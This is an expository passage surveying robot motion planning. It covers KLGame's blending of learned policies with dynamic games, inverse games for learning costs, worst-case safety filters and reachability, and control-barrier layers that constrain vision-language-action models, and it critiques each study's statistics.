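Driving games do not satisfy the theorem's conditions, because steering is nonlinear, collision costs are not convex, and a learned policy is rarely Gaussian. Finding an exact feedback equilibrium for such a game is generally intractable, even without reference policies, so KLGame solves a series of simplified games that each satisfy the conditions.

The solver starts from a *nominal trajectory*, a guess at how all the agents will move over the next few seconds. It replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation around this guess, and the costs with quadratic ones. It also replaces each reference with a Gaussian by *Laplace approximation*, which centres the Gaussian on a peak of the reference and sets its variance from how sharply the log-probability curves there. Finding a peak for every possible state would be too slow, so Lidard and colleagues sample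 the reference along the nominal trajectory, average the samples, and compute a simple feedback rule that tracks the averages.

In the backward pass, the solver works from the last time step to the first and computes each agent's gains with the Riccati equations. In the forward pass, it simulates all the agents using their new average actions, which gives a new nominal trajectory. The solver repeats the two passes until the trajectory stops changing.

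A full update can move the agents so far that the approximations no longer hold, and the process may then diverge. A *line search* prevents this by halving the update until it passes a test, such as whether the agents' total cost has fallen or whether the new trajectory is close to the old one. The total-cost test is a heuristic, since a Nash equilibrium need not have a low total cost. Liu and colleagues point out that the original paper gives no theoretical support for this iterative version. Their proofs show that each simplified game has a unique Gaussian equilibrium under their assumptions, but not that the series of games converges.

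For references with several *modes*, such as one for each way round an obstacle, KLGame builds a *scenario tree*. The current state is the root, and each branch follows a different sequence of modes. In the backward pass, the future cost at a branching point is the weighted average of the costs along its branches. The solver returns a mixture of Gaussians, one for each mode. The robot executes one action, and the solver runs again from the new measured state.

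KLGame improves the actions within each mode but keeps the reference's weights for the modes themselves, whereas the exact blend also makes a mode less likely when its cost is high. Suppose the reference chooses evenly between passing on the left and passing on the right, and passing on the left costs 3λ more. The exact blend would go left about 5% of the time, while KLGame would still go left half the time. An engineer using KLGame therefore needs another way to rule out a dangerous mode.

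Each iteration takes time proportional to $HN^3n^3$, where $H$ is the number of branches, $N$ is the number of agents and $n$ is the number of variables in the joint state. Lidard and colleagues describe each car with four variables, so $n=4N$, and going from two cars to four multiplies the time by 64. The solver replanned ten times a second with about four agents on a desktop computer.

### The three driving experiments

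In the simplest experiment, two cars approach a pair of tollbooths on a two-lane road. Both get a bonus for using different lanes, and car 2 strongly prefers lane 1, where car 1 already is. Car 1 should change lanes, but crossing the lane boundary carries a penalty, and a solver that improves its plan only in small steps never crosses it. In 100 trials run by Lidard and colleagues, ILQGames, the solver that KLGame extends, never put the cars in different lanes. A maximum-entropy game did so in 28% of trials, but only 68% of its trials were safe. KLGame succeeded in every trial, and no car collided or left the road.

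The reference in the tollbooth experiment, however, was a constant turn rate that the researchers used in place of real tollbooth data. The experiment shows that a good reference can get the solver out of a poor equilibrium, but not that a learned policy would provide such a reference.

The racing experiment did use human data. Two expert drivers raced in a simulator, and the researchers trained a network to infer how the drivers weighted lap time, collisions and track limits. They then solved a game with those weights to get an aggressive overtaking policy, which they used as the reference. In the tests, the robot car started behind a defending rival on a simulated Thunderhill track in California, and only the robot car had to avoid collisions.

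In the demonstration runs, the car stayed behind the rival at λ = 0 and overtook safely at λ = 50. At λ = 50,000 it crashed, as it did when following the reference alone. The researchers then added a second mode, in which the car followed the rival at a constant distance or defended its lead once ahead. Before each decision, the computer checked the overtaking plan for collisions and switched to the second mode if it found one. With this mode, the car overtook safely even at λ = 50,000, but at λ = 5 it drove too cautiously to overtake.

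They then ran four policies in the same 100 races, with varying starting positions and a rival of varying aggressiveness:

| Policy | Safe races | Races with an overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 73 | 100 |
| Reference + following mode and collision check | 90 | 86 |
| Blend | 85 | 96 |
| Blend + following mode and collision check | 95 | 92 |

Much of the improvement from 73 to 95 safe races came from the following mode and collision check, which raised the reference's score from 73 to 90 without blending. Adding blending to the policy with the check gave five more safe races and six more with an overtake. If the two policies were equally good, a standard test that treats the races as independent samples gives about an 18% chance of a gap at least this large on either measure. The evidence for blending is stronger without the check, where the blend had 85 safe races against the reference's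 73 and the corresponding chance is about 4%. The result also suggests that blending can recover some of the overtaking that the check prevents, because a better plan triggers the check less often. The best policy still failed in 5 of 100 races.

The largest experiment used Waymax, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic. The reference policy was MTR (Motion Transformer), a pretrained network that predicts several possible trajectories for each road user and gives each a probability. It predicts each road user separately, so the most likely trajectories for two cars can collide. In one scene, where a car pulled out from behind a parked vehicle, the MTR policy led to a collision after 1.8 seconds, while KLGame made both cars yield.

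Lidard and colleagues tested each planner in 500 difficult scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The other car followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for keeping a distance, so it did not behave as the game assumed. KLGame collided in 45 scenarios (9%) and MTR in 60 (12%), but KLGame strayed slightly further from the recorded trajectories. Its average deviation over eight seconds was 2.45 m, compared with 2.19 m for MTR.

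This difference may be due to chance. If the planners were equally safe, two independent sets of 500 scenarios would still differ by 15 or more collisions about 12% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about −1 to 7 percentage points. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take about 1,600 scenarios per planner.

The planners faced the same scenarios, though, so comparing their results scenario by scenario would be a more sensitive test. The difference would be statistically significant at the 5% level if both planners collided in at least 27 of the same scenarios, but Lidard and colleagues report only the totals. The Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula that uses no learning or game, collided in about 50 scenarios when used as a planner, so KLGame's advantage over it is even smaller.

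### Vision-language-action models and games

MTR is very different from a VLA. Its input is a map and the tracked positions of road users, and its output comes with explicit probabilities. As of December 2026, no published study appears to blend a VLA with a dynamic game solver.

A VLA would be harder to use as the reference. KLGame queries the reference at future states along the nominal trajectory, and a VLA would need camera images of those states. The engineer could instead sample several action chunks from the current image, group them into modes and fit a Gaussian to each mode. The chunks would be fixed plans, much like MTR's trajectories, so they would not react to what the other agents do later in the plan. The engineer would also need references for those other agents, which a VLA trained to control one robot does not provide.

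The closest work with generative robot policies is *Coordinated Diffusion* (Peters, Ferranti and colleagues, 2026). It trains a separate diffusion policy for each of two robot arms, then coordinates the arms to move an object that neither can carry the whole way. Because both arms share a single cost, the game reduces to one minimisation over their joint actions. The solution is the same exponential formula as for a single robot, with the product of the two pretrained policies as the reference. The method samples from it by steering the denoising with costs computed on trial samples, which works even if the cost function has no usable gradient.

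The method worked in simulation and on real arms without any demonstrations of the arms cooperating. But Peters and colleagues found that the single-arm demonstrations must cover the movements that cooperation requires, which fits the rule that a blend cannot use actions its reference never takes. A shared cost function also suits two arms with one owner better than two drivers who both want to go first.

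Other researchers build the game into the learned model. *WCog-VLA* (2026) describes a driving VLA trained partly on 85,000 explanations of traffic scenes written by another AI model. Each explanation treats the scene as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and the others respond. In *ReWAM*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the actions of the robot car and other road users in rounds. In each round, each road user responds to the others' plans from the previous round. This avoids computing an equilibrium while driving. The model scored 90.6 on the NAVSIM driving benchmark, against 90.4 for the best earlier model in their comparison.

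Such models can learn patterns of give and take that nobody has written down as a cost. But unlike KLGame, neither has an explicit collision cost that an engineer could raise after an accident. *Driving is a Game* (2025) states that no approach had yet unified state-of-the-art predictors and planners in a single game-theoretic framework. KLGame came close by using MTR, but its planner had only a few generic cost terms.

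### Choosing the blending weight

Lidard and colleagues give no method for choosing λ, which they list as a limitation. Their racing runs don't help much, since the plain blend succeeded at λ = 50 and crashed at λ = 50,000, and they report no results for values in between.

Liu and colleagues make λ depend on the state:

$$\lambda^i(x) = \lambda_{\min} + (\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

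Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or agent and $\sigma$ is 1 m. In a simulated motorway merge, λ settled at about 4.85 when the nearest hazard was 0.3 m away. The reported value at 2.5 m is about 1.02, although the formula gives 0.70.

Holding an agent closely to its reference near a hazard is compatible with the racing result, mostly because the references differ. The racing reference was a fixed, aggressive policy that failed in 27 of 100 races, and a large λ made the car copy it. Liu and colleagues centre their reference on the solver's current nominal trajectory, which starts as an expert's and which they assume to be collision-free at every iteration. A large λ near an obstacle therefore limits how far one iteration can move the plan away from a trajectory that is already safe.

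Because this reference moves with the plan, its effect should fade as the iterations converge. For a single robot, the final trajectory would in principle be the same as with no reference. In a game, λ still has some effect because it changes how strongly each agent reacts to the others in the solver's model. 5 and 50,000 are not comparable either, since the two studies use different cost functions.

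Liu and colleagues did not test a bad reference. Their expert demonstrations came from simulation, and they name this as a limitation.

Their evidence for the varying weight is also weak. They ran 50 trials in each of four settings: groups of two, four and 20 agents changing places, and five cars at a motorway merge. In total, the full method had 6 collisions, the same method with a fixed λ had 10, and KLGame had 12. If the collisions are independent, two equally safe methods would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 12 about a quarter of the time. They also report 500 trials of the place-changing task without a collision, which is hard to reconcile with the two collisions in their 50 trials with four agents. The method also ran on real hardware, with two small wheeled robots and a person, and took an average of 35 milliseconds per plan.

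Distance may be the wrong signal for setting λ, because it does not indicate whether the reference is about to do something dangerous. An engineer could instead simulate the reference's plan and lower λ when that plan leads to a collision. The racing car's collision check was similar, but it switched modes instead of changing λ.

### Learning the costs from demonstrations

A game solver needs a cost for every agent, but a robot cannot directly observe what other drivers want. In AIhub's *Interview with Haimin Hu* (2025), Hu argued that robots should reduce this uncertainty while they operate, for example by learning whether a driver wants to merge, cut in behind or stay in lane. *Inverse games* address the problem by inferring costs that would explain recorded behaviour.

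Liu and colleagues define four cost terms by hand: distance to the goal, closeness to other agents, leaving the lane and control effort. A neural network then estimates how much weight each agent gives to each term, based on recent movements and, where available, a map. They trained the network on 500 expert trajectories, comparing each with 30 simulated alternatives. An engineer can still interpret the weights. For example, a low weight on closeness to others means that the agent tolerates near misses.

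Sun and Murphey (2025), in *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, learn the cost of interaction itself. They first treat each person in the recordings as if nobody else were there, and train a generative model of how individuals move. This model becomes the reference in a game where agent $j$ minimises

$$J^j = \sum_{k\neq j} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\gamma\big] + D_{KL}(\pi^j\,\|\,\bar\pi^j).$$

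Here $\bar\pi^j$ is the individual model, and $\ell_\gamma$ is a neural network that assigns a cost to the states and actions of each pair of agents. Training solves for the equilibrium and adjusts the network to make the recorded actions more probable under it. *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2025) gives the full method, which can also adapt to new observations in real time.

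The formula has no λ because the network can learn the right scale for the cost. It learns from the recordings how far people depart from their individual habits to avoid each other, so nobody has to tune λ by hand.

Sun and Murphey trained the method on 50 demonstrations and tested it in 100 trials with five simulated agents crossing a shared space. The robot kept further from the other agents than it did with the individual model alone, and navigated no less efficiently. It performed about as well as the policy that produced the demonstrations. These results are preliminary. The demonstrations came from simulated agents running ILQGames, and real pedestrians may not behave like players in an equilibrium.

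Learning the cost this way also gives up some of the control that made a model-based approach attractive. A collision penalty inside a neural network is about as hard to inspect as the reference policy. Demonstrations also provide little information about how bad a collision is, because skilled people rarely collide and many different penalties would explain the same careful behaviour. The racing reference came from an inverse game whose cost terms included collision avoidance, and it still failed in more than a quarter of its races.

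## Overriding the learned policy: safety filters from a worst-case game

A blend or a game penalizes collisions, so the combined policy makes them less likely without ruling them out. A *safety filter* instead passes the learned policy's actions through unchanged until one of them could make a failure unavoidable, and then it changes or replaces that action.

When a door opens ahead of the corridor robot, a filter would let it continue at full speed while the door is far enough away, and make it brake at the last safe moment every time. The filter does not need the policy's parameters, and it can supervise a human instead of a neural network. In May 2016, for example, an automatic system took control of a military aircraft from its pilot and pulled it out of a dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

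Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, divide a safety filter into a monitor that judges each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe by itself, and a rule for intervening. They prove that the robot stays safe for all time, whatever the learned policy proposes, if it starts where the fallback works and only executes actions after which the fallback would still work. The robot might never need to use the fallback. The proof covers only the disturbances included in the model. Even so, Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, argue that learned controllers need a provable mechanism of this kind because they rarely come with formal guarantees.

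### The last safe moment to brake

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor at 2 m/s. It can brake at 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds, and a person may walk towards it at up to 1.6 m/s. Any contact while the robot is still moving counts as a failure. The robot covers 0.2 m during the delay and 0.5 m during the half-second of braking. In those 0.6 seconds the person covers 0.96 m. The robot therefore has to start braking while the gap is at least 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.66 m.

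At a gap of 1 m nobody has been hurt, but braking can no longer prevent a collision if the person keeps walking. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that violates no constraint now can still make a later failure unavoidable. A filter that only checked for contact would act too late. The filter therefore needs the *safe set*, the states from which some available control can prevent failure indefinitely.

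The safe set depends on the definition of failure. If contact with a stationary robot also counted, no gap would be large enough for a robot that can only brake, because the person could walk into it after it stopped.

### The worst-case game

To find the safe set for other robots, engineers choose a *margin function* $g(x)$, which is negative in failure states and positive or zero elsewhere. In the corridor it can be the gap in metres. They then set up a game in which the robot chooses its control $u$ to maximize the smallest margin along its trajectory, and an adversary chooses a disturbance $d$ to minimize it. The disturbance stays within stated limits and covers whatever the dynamics model does not predict, such as the person's steps, a gust of wind or a worn motor.

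The *value function* $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that results when both sides play as well as they can. Hsu and Fisac's review gives the equation for it as

$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d} V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}, \qquad V_H(x)=g(x),$$

where $H$ is the last time step. This is the *safety Bellman equation*, also called the Isaacs equation after Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Control engineers call the whole approach *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. An ordinary Bellman equation adds up costs, so good progress later can make up for a bad moment. Here the outer minimum preserves the worst moment, and nothing later can cancel a collision.

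The order of the inner terms also matters. The robot chooses first and the adversary responds, which gives the adversary the advantage. Christie and Losey explain in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* that safety requires this order because a real robot cannot see the person's move before choosing its own. The reverse order would let the robot always pick the best reply to that move.

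A computer solves the equation backwards from the last step. In the corridor, with steps of 0.1 seconds, full braking removes 0.4 m/s per step. During the final step the robot slows from 0.4 m/s to a stop and covers 2 cm while the person covers 16 cm, so at 0.4 m/s the robot needs a gap of 18 cm. One step earlier, at 0.8 m/s, the robot will cover another 6 cm and the person another 16 cm, so it needs 40 cm. The same calculation gives 66 cm at 1.2 m/s, 96 cm at 1.6 m/s and 1.30 m at 2 m/s. The delay adds 36 cm, which brings the total back to 1.66 m. If the game ends when the robot stops, the value at 2 m/s is the current gap minus 1.66 m, or 1.34 m for a gap of 3 m.

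For a task without a fixed end, the computer continues backwards until the values stop changing. The result gives both the largest possible safe set and a safety policy:

$$\Omega^* = \{x : V(x)\ge 0\}, \qquad \pi^*(x) = \arg\max_{u}\min_{d} V\big(f(x,u,d)\big).$$

Hsu and colleagues show that these are enough, in principle, to build a perfect filter, which overrides an action only if it could take the robot out of $\Omega^*$. A task policy designed for the filtered robot can then perform as well as any safe policy can. This isn't guaranteed for a pretrained policy, which wasn't designed for the filtered robot. An override can put the robot in a state that no demonstrator visited, where the policy may do its task badly even though the filter keeps the robot safe. Some planners avoid this problem by anticipating the filter's overrides.

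### Assumptions about the person

The size of the forbidden region depends heavily on what the person might do:

| Assumed limit on the person | Gap needed at 2 m/s |
|---|---|
| Stands still | 0.70 m |
| Walks at up to 1.6 m/s | 1.66 m |
| Walks fast, up to 2 m/s | 1.90 m |
| Runs at up to 5 m/s | 3.70 m |
| Rides a Segway at up to 8 m/s | 5.50 m |

Slowing from 2 m/s to 1 m/s reduces the gap the robot needs for someone walking at 1.6 m/s from 1.66 m to 0.79 m. At 2 m/s, the robot needs 2.96 m if a wet floor halves its braking. With normal braking, it would need 3.46 m if the filter could act only between half-second action chunks, so it is much better to check actions within a chunk.

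Worst-case filters have a reputation for making robots too timid. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap on a moderately busy motorway. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this problem to the limits the designer chooses. The filter guards against the worst case within a specified set of events, and the designer can exclude events that do not matter. The paper compares this with lifts, which engineers certify for every load up to 300 kg rather than for 95% of those loads.

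The two guarantees have the same form, but people's actions are harder to bound than a lift's load. A lift can weigh its passengers and stay still if they are too heavy, whereas a corridor robot designed for walkers cannot stop somebody from running, and a runner at a gap of 2 m would break the guarantee. Christie and Losey let the designer adjust the range of human actions, which makes the choice explicit but does not determine what the range should be.

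### Switching and smooth correction

The simplest filter based on the value function is a switch. It executes the learned policy's action if $V$ would stay at or above zero under the worst disturbance, and otherwise uses $\pi^*$. Control engineers call this a *least-restrictive* filter because it interferes only near the boundary of the safe set. Its drawback is chatter. If the learned policy keeps driving towards the person, the filter brakes hard, the gap becomes acceptable again, the policy speeds up, and the cycle repeats.

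A smooth filter limits how fast the robot may use up its margin. A simple version requires

$$\min_{d} V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \ge \beta V(x), \qquad 0\le\beta<1,$$

and picks the action closest to the learned policy's proposal that satisfies this. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the switch's test. Suppose the filter checks ten times a second. At constant speed, the gap in the corridor can shrink by 36 cm between checks, so the switch has to brake once the gap is below 2.02 m. With $\beta=0.5$ the filter starts slowing the robot at 2.38 m, and with $\beta=0.9$ at 5.26 m. The correction is gentler but begins sooner.

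Control barrier functions use the same kind of rule, and *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the value function is a valid control barrier function. The paper compares the smooth filter with the switch on a simulated four-legged robot, with an adversary trained to make the robot fail. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the smooth filter, in 19 with the switch and in 8 with no filter. The smooth filter also changed the task policy's actions less than the switch did.

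With an exact value function, both filters would be safe from any state in the safe set. Oh and colleagues used a learned approximation, which probably explains the gap. A switch intervenes only when the estimated margin is nearly zero and a small error can cause a fall, whereas a smooth filter starts correcting earlier, while there is still room for error. Fifty trials without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

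Smoothness matters to people who share control with the filter. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) tested a smooth filter with human drivers in AI-assisted motor racing. The filter made driving safer than no assistance and preserved the drivers' sense of control significantly better than a least-restrictive filter.

### Too many variables for a grid

Solving the safety Bellman equation exactly means storing $V$ on a grid of states. With only ten points per variable, the two-variable corridor problem needs 100 grid points. Six variables need a million, and the 12 variables that describe a drone's flight need a trillion. A walking robot with 36 variables would need $10^{36}$. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. The method also needs numerical values for the state, which a camera does not supply directly, although some researchers learn value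 functions from images.

*Adversarial reinforcement learning* replaces the grid with neural networks. One network controls a simulated robot and another, the adversary, chooses the disturbances. A third, the *critic*, estimates the margin that will result. After each batch of simulated steps, training moves the critic's estimate towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. It then adjusts the controller to raise the estimate and the adversary to lower it. The networks learn only from states that occur in simulation, and the method needs a simulator but no written equations for the robot's dynamics. The margin gives the networks much more to learn from than a record of whether the robot fell, because it also measures near misses.

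### The gameplay filter

Nguyen and colleagues used this approach to build a filter for two types of four-legged robot. The filter controls 12 joints, and its model uses all 36 state variables, which are 18 positions and angles and their rates of change. In training, which was simulated on flat ground, the adversary could push or pull any point on the robot's torso with a force of up to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg. The robot failed if it fell, meaning that any part other than a foot touched the ground.

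The controller's objective was to reach a low, stable stance without falling first. A simple position controller can hold that stance indefinitely, so reaching it within a few seconds is enough to establish lasting safety. Avoiding a fall during the simulation would not establish safety after it ends. In a simulated comparison, a filter that checked only for falls did worse than no filter when its horizon was short. The filter that required a stable stance kept the robot safe even with a horizon of ten steps, though it intervened more often.

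While the real robot walks, a computer repeatedly simulates the robot taking the task policy's next action and then following the learned fallback while the learned adversary attacks it. If the simulated robot reaches the stable stance within three seconds without falling, the real robot continues with the task policy. Otherwise it switches to the fallback. One simulated trajectory is enough if the adversary is the worst possible, because a fallback that withstands the worst adversary withstands all the others. *Model predictive shielding*, an older method, also simulates a fallback before accepting an action, but its basic version assumes a perfect model with no disturbance. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares such methods by the states in which each filter stays inactive.

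The researchers tested the filter on a Ghost Robotics S40 by pulling the robot with a rope. They also had the robot cross an incline and two foam mounds, up to 15 cm high, which it had not encountered in training. They compared the filter with one that relied on the critic's estimate instead of a simulated match, and with the walking policy alone.

| | Tugging: runs without a fall | Tugs withstood | Tugs withstood, up to about 55 N | Rough ground: runs without a fall |
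|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 33 of 35 | 10 of 10 |
| Critic filter | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 10 |
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 10 |

All three falls with the gameplay filter happened at peak forces of at least 52.7 newtons, just above the limit used in training. The filter was active for 17% of the time steps in the tugging test and 19% on rough ground. Successful crossings of the rough ground took 41.2 seconds on average with the filter and 16.4 seconds without it. The researchers caution that they pulled the rope by hand and could not reproduce identical conditions.

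On the other robot, a Unitree Go2, the filter prevented falls in 8 of 10 runs, including all five in which the tugs stayed within 50 newtons. It failed only at forces above 100 newtons. The filter was correcting a simple hand-written walking policy that fell in every run when used alone. The manufacturer's walking controller, with no filter, prevented falls in 7 of 10 runs, also including all five within 50 newtons. The test therefore shows that a filter can make a poor policy about as robust as a good commercial controller, but not how much the filter would add to a good controller.

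In a harder test, run in simulation, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary specifically to defeat the finished filter. The robot avoided falling in only 3% of 1,000 games against this adversary, compared with 84% when the pushes were random. Some falls may have been unavoidable from the starting state, since even random pushes caused falls in 16% of games. Still, the new adversary, which had the same limits as the filter's own adversary, found attacks that the filter's adversary had missed and that testing with random disturbances would not have revealed.

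### Making the robot's beliefs part of the game

A worst-case filter that cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a Segway rider must be designed for the Segway rider, which raises the required gap in the corridor from 1.90 m to 5.50 m. A standard safety analysis also assumes that the robot will never learn which one it is facing, although a second or two of observation would often be enough to tell.

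*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds the robot's beliefs to the state. The robot gives each type of person a probability and updates it after every observation. The adversary may take only actions that fit a type whose probability is above a threshold, such as 20%. If the probability of "Segway" falls to 10%, the adversary has to move like a pedestrian, but it regains the Segway's faster moves if the probability rises above the threshold again. The Bellman equation keeps its form, with the combined physical state and belief in place of $x$.

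Because the equation includes future belief updates, it accounts for an adversary who imitates a pedestrian before speeding up. It also lets the robot act to learn more. In one simulated crossing, the person alternated between the two kinds of movement to hide their type. The car steered left, the person's response showed that they were a pedestrian, and the car then passed safely in front.

A simplified version had five variables, few enough to solve on a grid. Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with each of four policies, first with people who respected the 20% threshold and then with people who sometimes acted as a type with a probability as low as 5%:

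| Policy | Failures, threshold respected | Average time | Failures, threshold broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the most likely type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% |
| Ignores types currently below 20% | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% |
| Always guards against both types | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% |

The Deception Game policy was nearly as fast as the optimistic one and had no failures while its assumption held, but it lost its guarantee when the assumption failed. Its speed therefore comes from trusting the robot's inference, and the designer has to choose a threshold that the inference system can justify.

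The largest version updated the beliefs with MTR, the traffic predictor used as the reference policy in KLGame's driving tests. MTR's 64 predicted movements for the other car added 192 variables to the eight physical ones. This shows that the method can work with a large pretrained predictor, but the test covered only one intersection, and the policy was a learned approximation with no guarantee.

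### What a neural approximation loses

An exact value function guarantees that the robot can stay safe from every state where $V\ge0$, as long as the model and its limits are right. A neural network's estimate of that function doesn't provide this guarantee, because it may be wrong in a few unknown states even if it is accurate in most.

The Deception Game experiments suggest how much approximation can matter. The larger problem had 18 variables, so Hu and colleagues had to use reinforcement learning instead of a grid. Their learned policy failed in 5.7% of trials against an adversary that respected the threshold, compared with none in the smaller problem, and in 36.4% against one that ignored it. The policy that always guarded against every type had been perfect on the grid, but its learned version failed in 5% to 22% of trials, depending on the simulated person, and usually ran out of time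 as well. The larger problem was also harder in other ways, so the approximation may not account for the whole difference.

The gameplay filter's imagined match reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The simulator predicts the robot's movements and the fallback is known exactly, so the main uncertainty is whether the adversary is strong enough. If the simulator is accurate, a simulated fall proves that some allowed disturbance would make the robot fall when it carries on and then uses this fallback. If the simulated robot survives, a better adversary might still have made it fall. The filter's alarms are therefore more trustworthy than its approvals, but a safety guarantee depends on the approvals. Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on the method alone in a system where failure would be unacceptable.

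Training can also fail to converge, because the controller and adversary learn together and each keeps adapting to the other's latest behaviour. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by treating training as a three-player game with a fixed order of moves. The critic moves first, accounting for how its estimates will affect the other two. The controller moves next and the adversary last, as in the safety Bellman equation. The adversary also learns at a faster rate, so that it stays close to its best response. Calculating how the other networks will respond to the critic requires second derivatives with respect to all their parameters, which increases the computation needed for each update.

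Wang and colleagues prove that this training converges locally, meaning that it settles at a suitable equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. At such an equilibrium, no small change to the adversary's parameters makes its attack stronger, but a very different attack might still succeed. The theorem therefore makes training more dependable but does not establish that the finished controller is safe. In tests on a real four-legged robot, the resulting policies withstood tugging better than those from a training method without the game structure.

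Hu proposes treating the trained controller as untrusted and checking it while the robot operates. The computer calculates a region that must contain every state the robot could reach under the fallback, for all allowed disturbances, rather than simulating a single disturbance sequence. If the whole region avoids failure and ends in a known safe set, the action is guaranteed to be safe for the modelled system, even if training went badly. However, the calculated region is larger than the true one, so the filter also rejects some safe actions.

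## Constraining the actions of a vision-language-action model

Filters based on a worst-case game need a value function or a fast simulator of the robot. For an arm working at a table, engineers often use a simpler rule that limits how fast the gripper may approach an obstacle. A small program between the VLA and the motors applies the rule, so the VLA needs no retraining.

*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) added an early example of this kind of layer to Octo, a pretrained robot policy, and tested it on a real arm playing air hockey. With the layer, the arm kept to its limits, such as not hitting the table. Without it, Octo broke them, and the violations grew as training went on, even though the training data contained safe expert demonstrations. The layer needs the robot's state, an equation of motion and constraints written as smooth functions,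 so it suits constraints on distance better than constraints on spills or contact forces, which require other filters.

### The nearest permitted action

A *control barrier function* $h(x)$ is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative outside it. Here it can be the distance in metres between the gripper and an obstacle. Like the smooth filter in a worst-case game, the layer limits how fast this margin may shrink, and allows only commands $u$ for which

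$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a decay rate per second. In the limiting case the distance follows $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero. A robot that starts in the safe region and always obeys the inequality therefore stays there, a property called *forward invariance*.

Of the commands that satisfy the inequality, the layer again picks the one closest to the VLA's:

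$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u-u_{\text{VLA}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u)\ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

This is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve in milliseconds. With one obstacle and an arm that follows velocity commands exactly, the solution is

$$u_{\text{safe}} = u_{\text{VLA}} + \max\big(0,\; -\alpha h - n\cdot u_{\text{VLA}}\big)\, n,$$

where $n$ is the unit vector pointing from the obstacle to the gripper. The layer removes excess speed towards the obstacle and leaves sideways movement alone.

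Suppose the gripper is 0.2 m from an obstacle, $\alpha$ is 2 per second, and the VLA outputs a velocity of 1 m/s straight towards the obstacle. The distance can shrink by at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m/s, so the layer cuts the speed to 0.4 m/s. At 0.1 m, the limit is 0.2 m/s. The layer would not change a retreat at 1 m/s.

At 0.4 m/s, the gripper moves 2 cm between checks if there are 20 checks a second. Checking only between half-second action chunks would be too slow, because the gripper would reach the obstacle before the next check.

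Suppose the camera overestimates the distance by 5 cm, so the real gap is 15 cm. The layer still allows 0.4 m/s, although the correct limit is 0.3 m/s. About 0.7 seconds later, the gripper touches the obstacle at 0.1 m/s. No alarm goes off, because the measured gap is still 5 cm. The contact speed is $\alpha$ times the error, so a decay rate of 10 per second would permit contact at 0.5 m/s.

An engineer can guard against this by subtracting 5 cm from every measured distance. But if the measurement was right, the gripper can never come within 5 cm of the obstacle, which may be too far to pick up a bowl beside a bottle.

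### AEGIS and the SafeLIBERO benchmark

An air hockey table stays in a fixed position, but on a kitchen counter the safety layer first has to find the obstacles, and it must not treat the object the robot is meant to pick up as one of them. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) presents AEGIS, a system that does both from camera images.

At the start of a task, AEGIS gives the instruction and an image to a vision-language model, which names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton". A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras turn the region into a 3D point cloud. AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid around the points and represents the gripper as another ellipsoid. The barrier function measures the separation between the two, with a decay rate of 10 per second. Each correction takes 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of the control cycle.

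To test the system, the researchers built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks with an obstacle in the scene. It has 16 tasks in four suites, and each task has two levels. In Level I the obstacle stands near the target object, and in Level II it blocks the arm's path. A full test runs 50 episodes of each of the 32 scenarios, or 1,600 episodes in total.

The underlying VLA was π0.5, from Physical Intelligence. Without a filter, it collided in 82.9% of episodes and completed 57.8% of tasks. AEGIS reduced collisions to 31.1% and raised task success to 67.5%. When the policies controlled only the gripper's position, not its rotation, AEGIS reduced collisions from 81.3% to 22.1% and raised success from 50.9% to 68.1%. OpenVLA-OFT, another unfiltered VLA, collided in 84.9% of episodes in that setting and completed 22.8% of tasks.

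A filter can raise success because a collision often spoils the task, for example when an obstacle falls and hides the target. But on the suite of long, multi-stage tasks, AEGIS lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3% when the policy controlled both position and rotation.

AEGIS has a theorem that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, assuming that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. The perception software can break the second assumption. Before fitting the ellipsoid, it discards the farthest 20% of the points to remove stray measurements, which can also remove real parts of the obstacle, such as the handle of a jug.

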